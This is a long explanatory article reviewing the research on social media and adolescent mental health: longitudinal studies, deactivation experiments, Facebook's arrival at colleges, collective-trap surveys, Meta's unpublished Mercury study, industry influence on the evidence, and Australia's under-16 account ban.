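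Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies Odgers cited do not support her claim, and that newer work mostly points the other way. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies that support their side, followed 11,876 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. The medical news outlet AJMC (2025) gives the effects as 0.07 and 0.09, which are small.

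Comparing children with themselves over time removes confounding by anything that stays the same. If a girl's family income did not change, it can't explain why her mood was lower in one year than in another, but her parents' divorce still could.

Cheng and colleagues used the same approach and got a different result. They used survey data from 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, collected each autumn from 2021 to 2023. A rise in a pupil's time on social media did not predict more symptoms a year later, in girls or boys. Symptoms did not predict later use either, which counts against Odgers's explanation as well as Haidt's. The results were similar when they separated chatting and posting from scrolling.

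The blog Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) summed up the Manchester result as "Zero". The estimate for girls was close to zero, and at the upper end of its margin of error, an extra hour a day predicted an increase of about 0.014 standard deviations in symptoms a year later. If the effect grew in proportion, five extra hours would predict an increase of at most 0.07. A large delayed effect of that kind is therefore unlikely, at least on average. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, however, because some pupils answered only once and so provided no direct information about change.

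The method can miss some harms. Suppose a girl has spent six hours a day on social media since she was ten, and this has kept her somewhat sadder than she would otherwise have been. Neither her use nor her mood changes from year to year, so the analysis treats her sadness as a stable trait. It would also miss the harm from a bad evening online that she had forgotten by the next autumn. In Manchester, girls who generally used social media more also tended to have more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.27 between the stable parts of use and symptoms. Either steady harm or confounding could produce that pattern.

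The American study found the opposite pattern. Mood was associated with changes in an individual child's social media use, but not with whether the child generally used it more or less than other children. Age may be part of the explanation. The American children were just starting, and their average use rose from about seven minutes a day to more than an hour, while many of the Manchester pupils already spent several hours a day online. The first hour of daily use may have a larger effect than the fifth. Also, parents reported the children's moods in the American study, whereas the Manchester pupils reported their own.

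*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, a 2022 paper by Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues, supports the idea that age matters. In British data, higher use predicted a later fall in life satisfaction for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both at 19. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a Melbourne study of 1,195 young people, also found the largest risks at 12 and 13. High depressive symptoms a year later were more common among girls of that age who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one, by about 11 girls in every 100 (with a margin of error from 3 to 19). But the Manchester girls were also 12 or 13 at the start, so age cannot fully explain why the results differ.

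### When non-users do worse

In January 2026, JAMA Pediatrics published a study by Ben Singh and colleagues of 100,991 Australian students in grades 4 to 12. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* reports that the association between social media use and low well-being was U-shaped, with the lowest odds among moderate users. In grades 7 to 9, the odds of low well-being were 3.13 times as high for the girls who used social media most as for moderate users, and 2.25 times as high for boys. If 15% of the girls who used it moderately had low well-being, about 36% of the girls who used it most would too.

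By grades 10 to 12, however, teenagers who used no social media also did worse than moderate users. The girls' odds of low well-being were 1.79 times as high, and the boys' were 3.00 times as high. Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* says moderate use meant up to 12.5 hours a week. It quotes Singh's view that helping teenagers find a middle ground may be more effective than a ban.

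The study can't support that advice on its own. A 17-year-old boy with no account in 2022 was unusual. He may have had no friends to write to, or a disability that affected both his well-being and his internet use. He may also have been lonely because his classmates arranged everything online. The comparison would then make social media look beneficial, even though his classmates' use of it had harmed him.

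### Compulsive use

Many researchers now ask whether teenagers can control their social media use rather than how much time they spend on it. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Pediatrics that followed 11,279 American adolescents through five yearly assessments, starting at an average age of 12. Nagata also led this study, which came from the same national project as Nagata's earlier paper. Each year, adolescents with an account rated how often they thought constantly about social media, needed more of it, used it to lift their mood, felt restless without it, failed to cut back, or had conflicts because of it. Parents reported on the adolescents' depression and anxiety.

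In the middle teenage years, a rise in either compulsive use or depressive symptoms tended to precede a rise in the other, most clearly in girls. A girl who feels low might scroll until two in the morning, feel worse the next day and scroll again. Haidt and Odgers could therefore both be partly right.

Anxiety showed no such cycle. *Problematic Social Media Use in Adolescents and Young Adults*, a 2022 review, puts the correlation of compulsive use with anxiety at 0.35 and with depression at 0.27, so anyone relying on one-off surveys would have expected anxiety to show the stronger cycle. Something else may make teenagers both anxious and prone to compulsive use, or the effects may come and go too quickly for yearly surveys to detect.

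Average scores for compulsive use stayed around 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the results do not mean that most teenagers were addicted. Since the questionnaire asked about using social media to escape a bad mood, it may also have partly measured the mood itself. Reports from parents reduce this problem, though a parent who sees a daughter constantly using her phone may be quicker to call her depressed. Ordinary activity seems less harmful. Steinsbekk, Nesi and Wichstrøm (2023), in *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression*, interviewed 810 Norwegian children every two years from age 10 to 16 and found that changes in how often they posted, liked or commented did not predict later symptoms.

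The link also appears in adults. An analysis of 183,000 American adults, published in August 2026, found that social media use was among the best predictors of self-reported depression. *Social media use ranks among the top predictors of depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the contribution of social media use rose once use passed about two and a half hours a day, and that the link held from 2014 to 2024.

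The word "predictor" is misleading because the data came from 11 separate surveys, each taken at one point in time. The model estimated who was already depressed and could not show whether the depression or the social media use came first. HealthDay's *150 minutes of social media daily tied to depression in adults* (2026) reports that the model was 71% to 75% accurate, but if 15% of adults had reported depression, a model that labelled nobody depressed would have been 85% accurate. A fairer measure is how often the model gives a depressed person a higher risk score than someone who is not depressed. In the weakest case it did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The large sample makes the correlation more certain but adds almost no evidence about cause.

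### How much of the trend could social media explain?

Suppose that the association in the British study of 14-year-olds is entirely causal. Girls who used social media for five or more hours a day had 2.65 times the risk of depression of those who used it for less than one, and about a quarter of girls were such heavy users. If nobody had been a heavy user before and lighter use is harmless, the spread of heavy use would multiply the rate of depression by

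0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.65 ≈ 1.41.

If this applied to American girls, it would raise the share with a depressive episode from 12% to about 17%. The actual share in 2019 was 23%, so heavy use would explain a little under half of the increase.

This estimate favors Haidt's case by treating the whole association as causal, but it also leaves out harm to lighter users and collective effects. Haidt and Rausch argue that once teenagers moved their social lives online, even those without accounts saw less of their friends, and that such collective effects could be much larger than the effects on individual users. They may be right, but the studies of individual users could not detect collective effects.

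Differences between countries are hard to explain by social media use alone. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues report in the *Executive summary* (2026) of the World Happiness Report that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. In the rest of the world, young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults', although social media is just as common. This could still be compatible with the nearly universal fall in PISA scores, which occurred among 15-year-olds between 2015 and 2018, whereas the happiness trend covers young adults over 15 years. If social media caused most of the Western decline, it must at least do more harm in some societies than in others.

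Critics offer other causes. Odgers mentions guns, discrimination, the opioid epidemic and the hardship that followed the 2008 financial crisis. *Unhealthy influencers?*, a 2024 Lancet editorial, adds widening inequality, tighter job markets and worry about climate change, and calls any causal link with social media "likely small", though possibly important. Haidt has replied that the American economy improved through most of the 2010s while teenagers' mental health got worse. Guns can help explain American suicides but not why British girls report more distress. No one has shown that any of these causes fits the dates and places better than social media does. The explanation may involve several of them, in proportions that differ from country to country.

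Researchers have also measured a rival explanation, whether children feel that they belong at school. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from low to high belonging is associated with four times as large a gain in life satisfaction as moving from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, the ratio is six. But the same girl reports both feelings, belonging and life satisfaction, on the same day, so they would correlate strongly even if neither caused the other. Social media might also reduce belonging, in which case part of the effect attributed to school would be due to social media.

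### Five causal chains

Researchers have proposed several routes by which social media could lower a teenager's mood, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported first step from social media use to poor mental health is lost sleep, since teenagers can notice that they stayed up late. In a study of 2,350 adolescents described in the review *Navigating the Algorithm*, those who used social media for more than three hours a day had more symptoms of depression and anxiety over time. Shorter sleep and taking longer to fall asleep explained part of the link. According to the review, poor sleep may also increase phone use, since a teenager who can't sleep may reach for the phone.

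The most striking figures are for comparing oneself with others. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) reports on a study of more than 4,000 Norwegians with an average age of 14. Such comparisons online accounted for 20% to 26% of the variation in their symptoms of depression and two anxiety disorders, at least 50 times Orben and Przybylski's figure for technology use. But feeling inferior to others is close to being a symptom of depression, so the questionnaire may have measured much the same thing twice. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, a 2026 study of younger adolescents, is more helpful because it looked at later changes in symptoms. How badly children felt after comparing themselves with someone better off predicted a rise in depressive symptoms, while how much they used social media did not.

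Harassment on social media is common. According to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, a shorter version of Haidt and Rausch's argument, 10.8% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had been bullied there in the past week. In the Norwegian study, hostility from others explained 3% to 6% of the variation in symptoms. Some of the children bullied online would have been bullied at school anyway, so researchers would need to know how much phones added to the bullying.

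The most detailed evidence on harmful content comes from single cases. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in 2017. Her inquest examined the posts she had seen, including many about depression and self-harm that algorithms had selected for her. In 2022 the coroner concluded that this material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. An inquest can examine one child's feed in more detail than any survey can, but it can't show how many others had similar feeds and came to no harm. Low mood may also lead a teenager to look at such posts, and the algorithm then supplies more.

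The fifth chain is that social media displaces time with friends in person. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 40 in 2020. The pandemic exaggerates the drop, but the decline began long before 2020. This chain is the hardest to test by comparing individuals, because teenagers who stay offline also see less of their friends when those friends are online instead.

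### Why "screen time" cannot separate them

Most of the large studies measure exposure in hours. Three girls might each report three hours a day on social media. One messages friends on the bus and after school. Another watches videos in bed until one in the morning. The third follows models and fitness accounts and checks them between lessons. All three would have the same measured exposure, though only the second loses sleep and only the third is likely to spend much time comparing herself with strangers.

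The effects of different uses can also cancel out. In the survey behind *Does gender matter?*, teenagers who presented themselves more online had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, while those who were more sociable online had fewer. The same use can also affect teenagers differently. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, a 2020 study, 63 Dutch teenagers answered questions several times a day for a week. After browsing, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the rest showed little change.

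Each chain calls for a different measurement and a different remedy:

| Causal chain | What researchers would need to record | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | The time of night, and when the child fell asleep | Keeping phones out of bedrooms |
| Comparison | Which accounts the child looks at, and how she feels afterwards | Hiding follower and like counts |
| Harassment | Messages received, and bullying at school | Blocking contact from strangers, faster moderation |
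| Harmful content | The posts that the algorithm selected | Changing what it recommends |
| Lost time with friends | What the child and her friends would otherwise have done | Getting a whole class to cut down together |

If lost sleep causes most of the harm, a limit of two hours a day would not protect a girl who spends both hours on social media after midnight. Social media companies already record much of what this table lists, including times, posts and messages, but most of the researchers in this dispute have had to ask teenagers to remember how long they were online.

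## Experiments that take people off social media

Haidt and Rausch's sixth line of evidence was experiments in which people felt better after cutting down on social media. Because researchers choose at random who cuts down, these experiments are better evidence of cause than the surveys. However, most participants have been adults, and nearly all the experiments measured the effect of one person quitting while everyone else kept using social media.

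### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues reported the first large deactivation experiment, which they ran in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They showed advertisements to 1.9 million Facebook users and asked those who responded how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. They kept people who used it for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102. After a first survey, they randomly chose whom to pay to deactivate, checked that those people's accounts stayed closed, and surveyed everyone again at the end.

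People who quit spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarized. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they used Facebook much less and asked for less money to give it up again. Some had probably overestimated how much they would miss it.

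### Six weeks before the 2020 election

Two years later, an overlapping team ran two experiments almost 20 times as large as any before (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*). The team worked with Meta, which placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. The main samples were 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, all aged 18 or over.

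The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the service for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because the comparison group also had a week off, everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. This reduced the risk that only one group would report feeling better because its members thought the researchers expected it.

After the first week, about 90% of the comparison group used the service on any given day, compared with 15% to 20% of those paid to stay away. The researchers adjusted for people who had slipped back. In the Facebook experiment, the quitters had cut their days of use by 87% relative to the comparison group, and their mood was better by about 0.052 standard deviations. The estimated effect of staying away completely was therefore

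0.052 / 0.87 ≈ 0.060 standard deviations.

Quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. Both figures combine answers to three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Quitting Facebook would move a person from the median to a score higher than 52.4% of people originally had. The average psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, so quitting Facebook had about 22% of that effect and quitting Instagram about 15%.

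The Instagram result is less certain. If quitting had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large only 1.6% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But the researchers measured 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three of the 61 would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if quitting affected none of them. After the researchers corrected for this, the Instagram result no longer met their threshold for significance.

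Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group of users. That fits Haidt's concern about young women. But quitting Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people. Neither comparison was planned in advance, so both need repeating with new participants.

Some participants let the researchers track their app use. Quitting Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total phone use fell by only nine minutes. Quitting Instagram freed 20 minutes, and people spent essentially all of that time on other apps. Any benefit of quitting Instagram is therefore unlikely to have come from more time offline with friends. The experiment in effect compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and other apps. If Instagram and TikTok were equally bad for people, replacing one with the other would change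 nothing, so a trial could find no effect from quitting either.

Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the methods behind the dispute over teenagers. They compared heavy users with light ones, and then compared individuals with themselves over time, as if no experiment had taken place. Both methods gave results that differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing a benefit where the experiment showed harm, or the reverse. The participants were adults in an election season, but the result is a reason to doubt the survey evidence on both sides of that dispute.

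Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. Someone who depends on it to keep up with distant family would probably have refused, and might have felt worse after quitting. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, education and political party, but they couldn't adjust for how much people would have missed the service.

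### Why smaller trials disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The combined estimate of the benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, but results varied widely. Mosquera and colleagues studied 151 people who quit Facebook for a week and found an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations, while Lambert and colleagues studied 140 people who gave up all social media for a week and found 0.47.

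Some of this difference may be real, because people who give up all social media can't replace one service with another. But the margin of error in the seven trials averaged about 0.14 in either direction, so a typical trial could not distinguish a benefit of 0.11 from no benefit. Small trials with dramatic results are also more likely to be published, which would make the average too high.

Small trials can also miss a real benefit. In 2025 a Belgian team, Lemahieu and colleagues, pooled ten trials with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect of abstinence on mood or life satisfaction. A simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the benefit in the 2020 Facebook experiment. The pooled sample was about half the total needed, so it could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

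Null results continue to appear. Ferguson (2026), a psychologist and long-standing sceptic, discusses one in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* and argues that research has never consistently linked social media to young people's mental health. Ferguson is right that the average effects are small, but an effect of 0.06 is very hard to distinguish from zero without a sample as large as Meta could provide.

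### When Facebook reached the colleges

Facebook's growth between 2004 and 2006 was close to an experiment on whole communities. The company launched the site at Harvard in February 2004 and opened it to other colleges in stages, partly because its servers could handle only a limited number of users. To join, a student needed an e-mail address from a college where the site had opened.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges gave their students between 2000 and 2008.

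A simple comparison of colleges with and without Facebook in 2004 would have been misleading. Facebook reached selective colleges first, and students there already had worse mental health. Comparing each college before and after Facebook arrived would also mislead if students everywhere were becoming unhappier. The researchers therefore combined the two comparisons, a method economists call difference-in-differences. An invented example shows how it works:

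| | Depressed before | Depressed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that gets Facebook | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| College still waiting for it | 16% | 18% | 2 points |

Something that affected both colleges probably caused two points of the first college's increase. The remaining three points are the estimated effect of Facebook.

The method works only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. If academic pressure had been rising faster at selective colleges, the researchers would have mistaken its effects for Facebook's. They checked whether mental health at the early colleges was already getting worse before Facebook came, and allowed for different steady trends at early and late colleges. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. These checks make a hidden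 cause less likely, though a sudden change that happened to reach each college when Facebook did could still have misled them.

"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing one's job.

Students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered more. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which were less visible in posts. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook most likely did harm by leading students to compare themselves with their peers. For example, a student living off campus could now see photographs of a party she hadn't been invited to.

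By September 2005 about 85% of students at colleges with access to Facebook had a profile. The health survey didn't ask which students had one, but that hardly matters here because the researchers compared everyone at one college with everyone at another. Their estimate therefore includes effects on students who never joined, as well as collective effects within a college, such as a decline in parties that people heard about by word of mouth. A trial that paid one student at a time to quit would miss such collective changes, because they would affect both the quitters and the comparison group.

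The students' expectations are also less of a problem than in a deactivation experiment, because nobody had asked them to give anything up and the general health survey they answered had no questions about Facebook.

On average, 37% of the students who received the survey responded. Facebook had no news feed for most of this period, and few of the students could use it on a phone. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but they say this depends on relatively strong assumptions. An estimate from 2005 may not apply to the very different Facebook of 2015. Nobody can repeat the comparison for later versions, because most American colleges had access by the end of 2005 and the comparison group had disappeared, as it had in the HomeNet experiment.

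### Individual trials in a connected society

Amy Orben, one of the sceptics in the dispute over teenagers, has since helped to write a critique of relying on trials of individuals, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025). It argues that social media is a complex system, so adding up effects on separate people can't show how the whole behaves. A small or null result in a trial of individuals therefore doesn't show that society is unaffected.

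They compare such trials with an experiment on a power grid. Suppose engineers test whether high demand causes blackouts by increasing demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on, which suggests that high demand is harmless. If they increase demand at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. The substations with and without added demand again look alike, even though high demand caused the blackout.

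Stopping something may also fail to undo its effects. If regular users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would still speak Spanish, but that wouldn't show that Duolingo had taught them nothing. Someone who lost confidence over eight years on Instagram may not get it back in six weeks off it. The effects of quitting can also reverse over time. Smokers who quit are irritable and gain weight in the first fortnight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial.

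People in a trial also remain connected to everyone outside it. If researchers remove the algorithm from one woman's feed, she still sees posts that her friends found through their own algorithms. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports on a trial that cut more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months and found no measurable change in beliefs, trust in the media or polarization. That is good evidence that cleaning up one person's feed does little in three months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of cleaning up everyone's feed in a country for ten years, because the participants' friends and politicians were still reacting to the old feeds.

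Invented figures for a case like the town that arranged everything through an app show how far a trial could mislead. Suppose researchers measure well-being on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Situation | Well-being |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the service, including you | 5.0 |
| Everyone uses the service except you | 4.8 |
| Nobody uses the service | 6.0 |

The service has lowered everyone's well-being by one point, but people keep using it because quitting on their own would lower their well-being by another 0.2. A deactivation experiment compares only the first two rows, so it would correctly find the 0.2 drop but miss the one-point drop. A newspaper might then wrongly report that the service is good for people.

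In the real experiments, people who quit tended to feel slightly better. If the middle figure were 5.1, the trial would correctly show that quitting helps, but the benefit it measured, 0.1, would be only a tenth of the benefit if everyone quit.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Researchers cannot switch off TikTok for a whole society, but they can ask people what that would be worth to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students this in 2023 (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

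The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss an offer she would have liked, and one who asked for too little could end up with a payment she considered too low.

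On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to quit and Instagram users wanted $47. The researchers then asked how much students would want if all the other participants at their university were also being asked to quit for money. The averages fell to $39 and $37, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

Finally, the students considered a break in which they and every other participant at their university would leave the app. On average, they were willing to pay $24 for such a break from TikTok and $6 for one from Instagram, even though TikTok users had wanted an average of $55 to leave on their own.

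We can use these figures to calculate the value of quitting TikTok alone. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$24. Being the only one to leave is another $55 worse, or −$79. For Instagram, the values are −$6 when everyone uses it and −$53 for quitting alone. As in the invented example, the average user is best off when nobody uses the app and worst off when quitting alone.

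*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that students who did not use the apps would pay even more than users for a campus-wide break. Among non-users, 83% would pay something to remove TikTok and 56% to remove Instagram. This is more direct evidence of spillovers, since a break would not change these students' own use. Among users who wished the app did not exist, the most common reason for staying on it was fear of missing out.

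The researchers also tested whether students just like the idea of switching off technology. They asked about map apps, which are useful no matter who else uses them, and only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without these apps.

The brief describes a product market trap as a product that people feel pressured to use but wish did not exist. That seems too strong for TikTok. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a campus-wide four-week break from the app, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some people may want a month off from an app they would like to keep. For Instagram, 46% would pay for the break and 57% would prefer a world without the app.

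The students were also valuing something unfamiliar. The researchers said that a campus-wide break would go ahead only if they recruited two thirds of the university's students, and participants asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, so doubt may have lowered the averages. But only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have disliked the apps more than other students did.

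The largest uncertainty is whether the students were right about what would make them happier. In 2018, people who went a month without Facebook put a lower price on it afterward, so they had been wrong about the value of their own use. The students could be just as wrong about how other people's use affects them.

### Can a collective effect be assumed?

These findings make a collective harm plausible, but they do not measure one. The argument from complex systems implies that a small trial result could hide a large benefit as well as a large harm. If the last row were 4.5 instead of 6.0 in the example where the lone quitter scores 5.1, the trial would still find quitters better off by 0.1, but everyone would be worse off without the service. Perhaps quitters hear about jobs and parties from friends who are still online, and nobody would hear about them if everyone left. Individual trials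 can't show whether the last figure is 6.0 or 4.5, so anyone who believes in a large collective harm needs other evidence for it.

Facebook's arrival at colleges provides some evidence. If collective effects were ten times as large as individual ones, its arrival on a whole campus should have done far more harm than an individual trial would suggest. But the estimated effect of 0.085 is only about 40% larger than the 0.060 from the 2020 Facebook experiment, and slightly smaller than the 0.09 from 2018. The studies differed in their participants, years and questions, so subtracting one figure from another doesn't give the collective effect. The comparison also misses changes that take more than a few years or spread beyond a single college. Still, it is evidence against a very large collective effect, at least for the early Facebook.

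Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying larger units and recruiting connected groups rather than scattered individuals. For example, researchers could randomly choose half of a set of schools, persuade the pupils there to cut down on social media together, and compare them with pupils at the other schools.

The main difficulty is that pupils at the same school resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand strangers. Suppose each school has 1,000 pupils and 2% of the variation in well-being is between schools rather than within them. The researchers would then need

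1 + 999 × 0.02 ≈ 21

times as many pupils as in a trial of individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would take more than 180 schools, but an effect of 0.2 would take only about 20. If the collective harm is as large as some critics fear, a trial of moderate size should therefore be able to find it. In practice, some pupils would refuse and many have friends at other schools, which would dilute the effect.

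### Project Mercury

Meta has also run a deactivation study that it did not publish. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes documents that American school districts obtained for their lawsuit against Meta and other social media companies. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others.

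The school districts allege that Meta then ended the research instead of publishing it or investigating further. Reuters reports that they also allege Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. According to Neowin's *Meta allegedly hid research findings related to mental health*, Meta concluded internally that media coverage of social media had tainted the findings, while the staff responsible for the study assured the company's leaders that the effect was causal.

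Meta's spokesman Andy Stone gave a different account. In remarks quoted by LegalReader, he said Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they expect to. The pilot failed to do this, he said, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

Expectation effects are a problem because someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for them may feel proud after a week without it, however Facebook was affecting their mood. But every deactivation experiment has this weakness, including those that Meta helped academics publish. In the 2020 election study, which began the same year, the researchers reduced the problem by having the comparison group quit for a week too. A failed pilot is a good reason to change the design, but it doesn't explain why Meta kept the results private when it could have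 published them with a warning.

The allegations come from one side of a lawsuit, whose lawyers chose which documents to quote. The findings are not surprising, since most published trials also point towards a small benefit from quitting. Any other findings that companies have kept private are more important.

### Industry influence on the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can distort the science of their products without faking anything. It compares these companies with the tobacco and asbestos industries, which concealed research on the harms of their products for decades. Technology companies have an additional advantage because they control most of the data that outsiders would need to check their claims.

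A company can mislead the public by publishing selectively. Suppose a product lowers users' mood by 0.1 standard deviations, and the company runs ten small trials, each with a standard error of 0.1. By chance, about 16% of such trials, or one or two of the ten, would show no harm. If the company published only those, the public would get a false impression even though every published result was honestly reported. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta has published studies linking Facebook to longer life, support in grief and higher voter turnout. These findings may all be correct, but outsiders can't tell what other studies Meta ran.

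A company can also influence research through the choice of method, such as testing only short breaks from a service. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also complain that researchers have applied different standards to benefits and harms. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted evidence of a benefit that chance would produce up to 10% of the time. The standard was stricter in the 2020 election study, where quitting Facebook seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump. Chance would produce that result 1.5% of the time, but it was no longer significant after the correction for multiple outcomes.

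That correction was reasonable in a study with 61 outcomes, and the researchers also reported the uncorrected figures. The unequal standards matter more, because anyone who looked only at which results were significant would conclude that the benefits were proven and the harms were not, even if the evidence for both were equally strong.

Companies can also fund researchers who already doubt that social media is harmful. Those researchers can then publish more and advance faster in their careers without changing their minds or doing anything dishonest. Meta may have tried to influence academic opinion more directly. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports on newly unredacted documents in which Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt. Such a plan makes it more important to know who paid for a study, but it doesn't make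 Haidt right, and many of his critics reached their conclusions independently.

The 2020 election study had stronger safeguards than most research done with a company. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But only Meta could place invitations in the feeds of 13 million people, close participants' accounts and record who logged back in. Academics who want to repeat the experiment on a later version of Instagram would need Meta's agreement or would have to use a much smaller sample recruited through advertisements.

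## Australia's under-16 ban and the lawsuits against platforms

On 29 November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law to stop children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. It did not wait for researchers to randomize schools or get better access to Meta's data. Courts can't wait for scientists to agree either, because a judge or jury must eventually decide each case on the evidence available.

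### What the law requires

The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, listed ten that it believed the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, but parents can't exempt a child by giving consent. The law doesn't cover messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox.

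Companies may choose how to check ages, for example by estimating a user's age from a photograph, but eSafety told them that simply asking users their age was not enough. The law restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

Parliament acted on evidence that was far from conclusive. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the research on social media and adolescents' health as largely correlational and the associations as often weak. A parliamentary committee had called social media a "wicked problem" because it brought both benefits and harms. The government presented the law as a way to reduce or delay children's exposure to online harm. This is a precautionary argument, that a government may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.

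Precaution can justify an age limit, but it doesn't establish that 16 is the right one. Susan Sawyer, a professor of adolescent health in Melbourne, suggested in June 2026 that Australia consider a lower age limit, because research pointed to much greater harm in early adolescence. EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents* reports that she also thought it was very hard to take social media away from children who already had it.

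Collingridge, who preferred decisions that are easy to correct, might have approved of some of the ban's arrangements. Parliament can repeal the law, and an independent review must take place within two years of the law taking effect. eSafety also began collecting data before the ban started, so researchers can compare the same children before and after it.

### The first year

eSafety recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in late 2025. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 of them who were still under 16 when they answered again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. But the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

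The fall in use was smaller partly because many children kept using the platforms without an account. About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not afterwards, and roughly three quarters of them still used the platforms. Among children who still had an account, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

eSafety had earlier published more encouraging figures. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%. eSafety had surveyed parents about six weeks after the law began, and if these figures came from parents, some of the apparent success may have been accounts that parents didn't know about.

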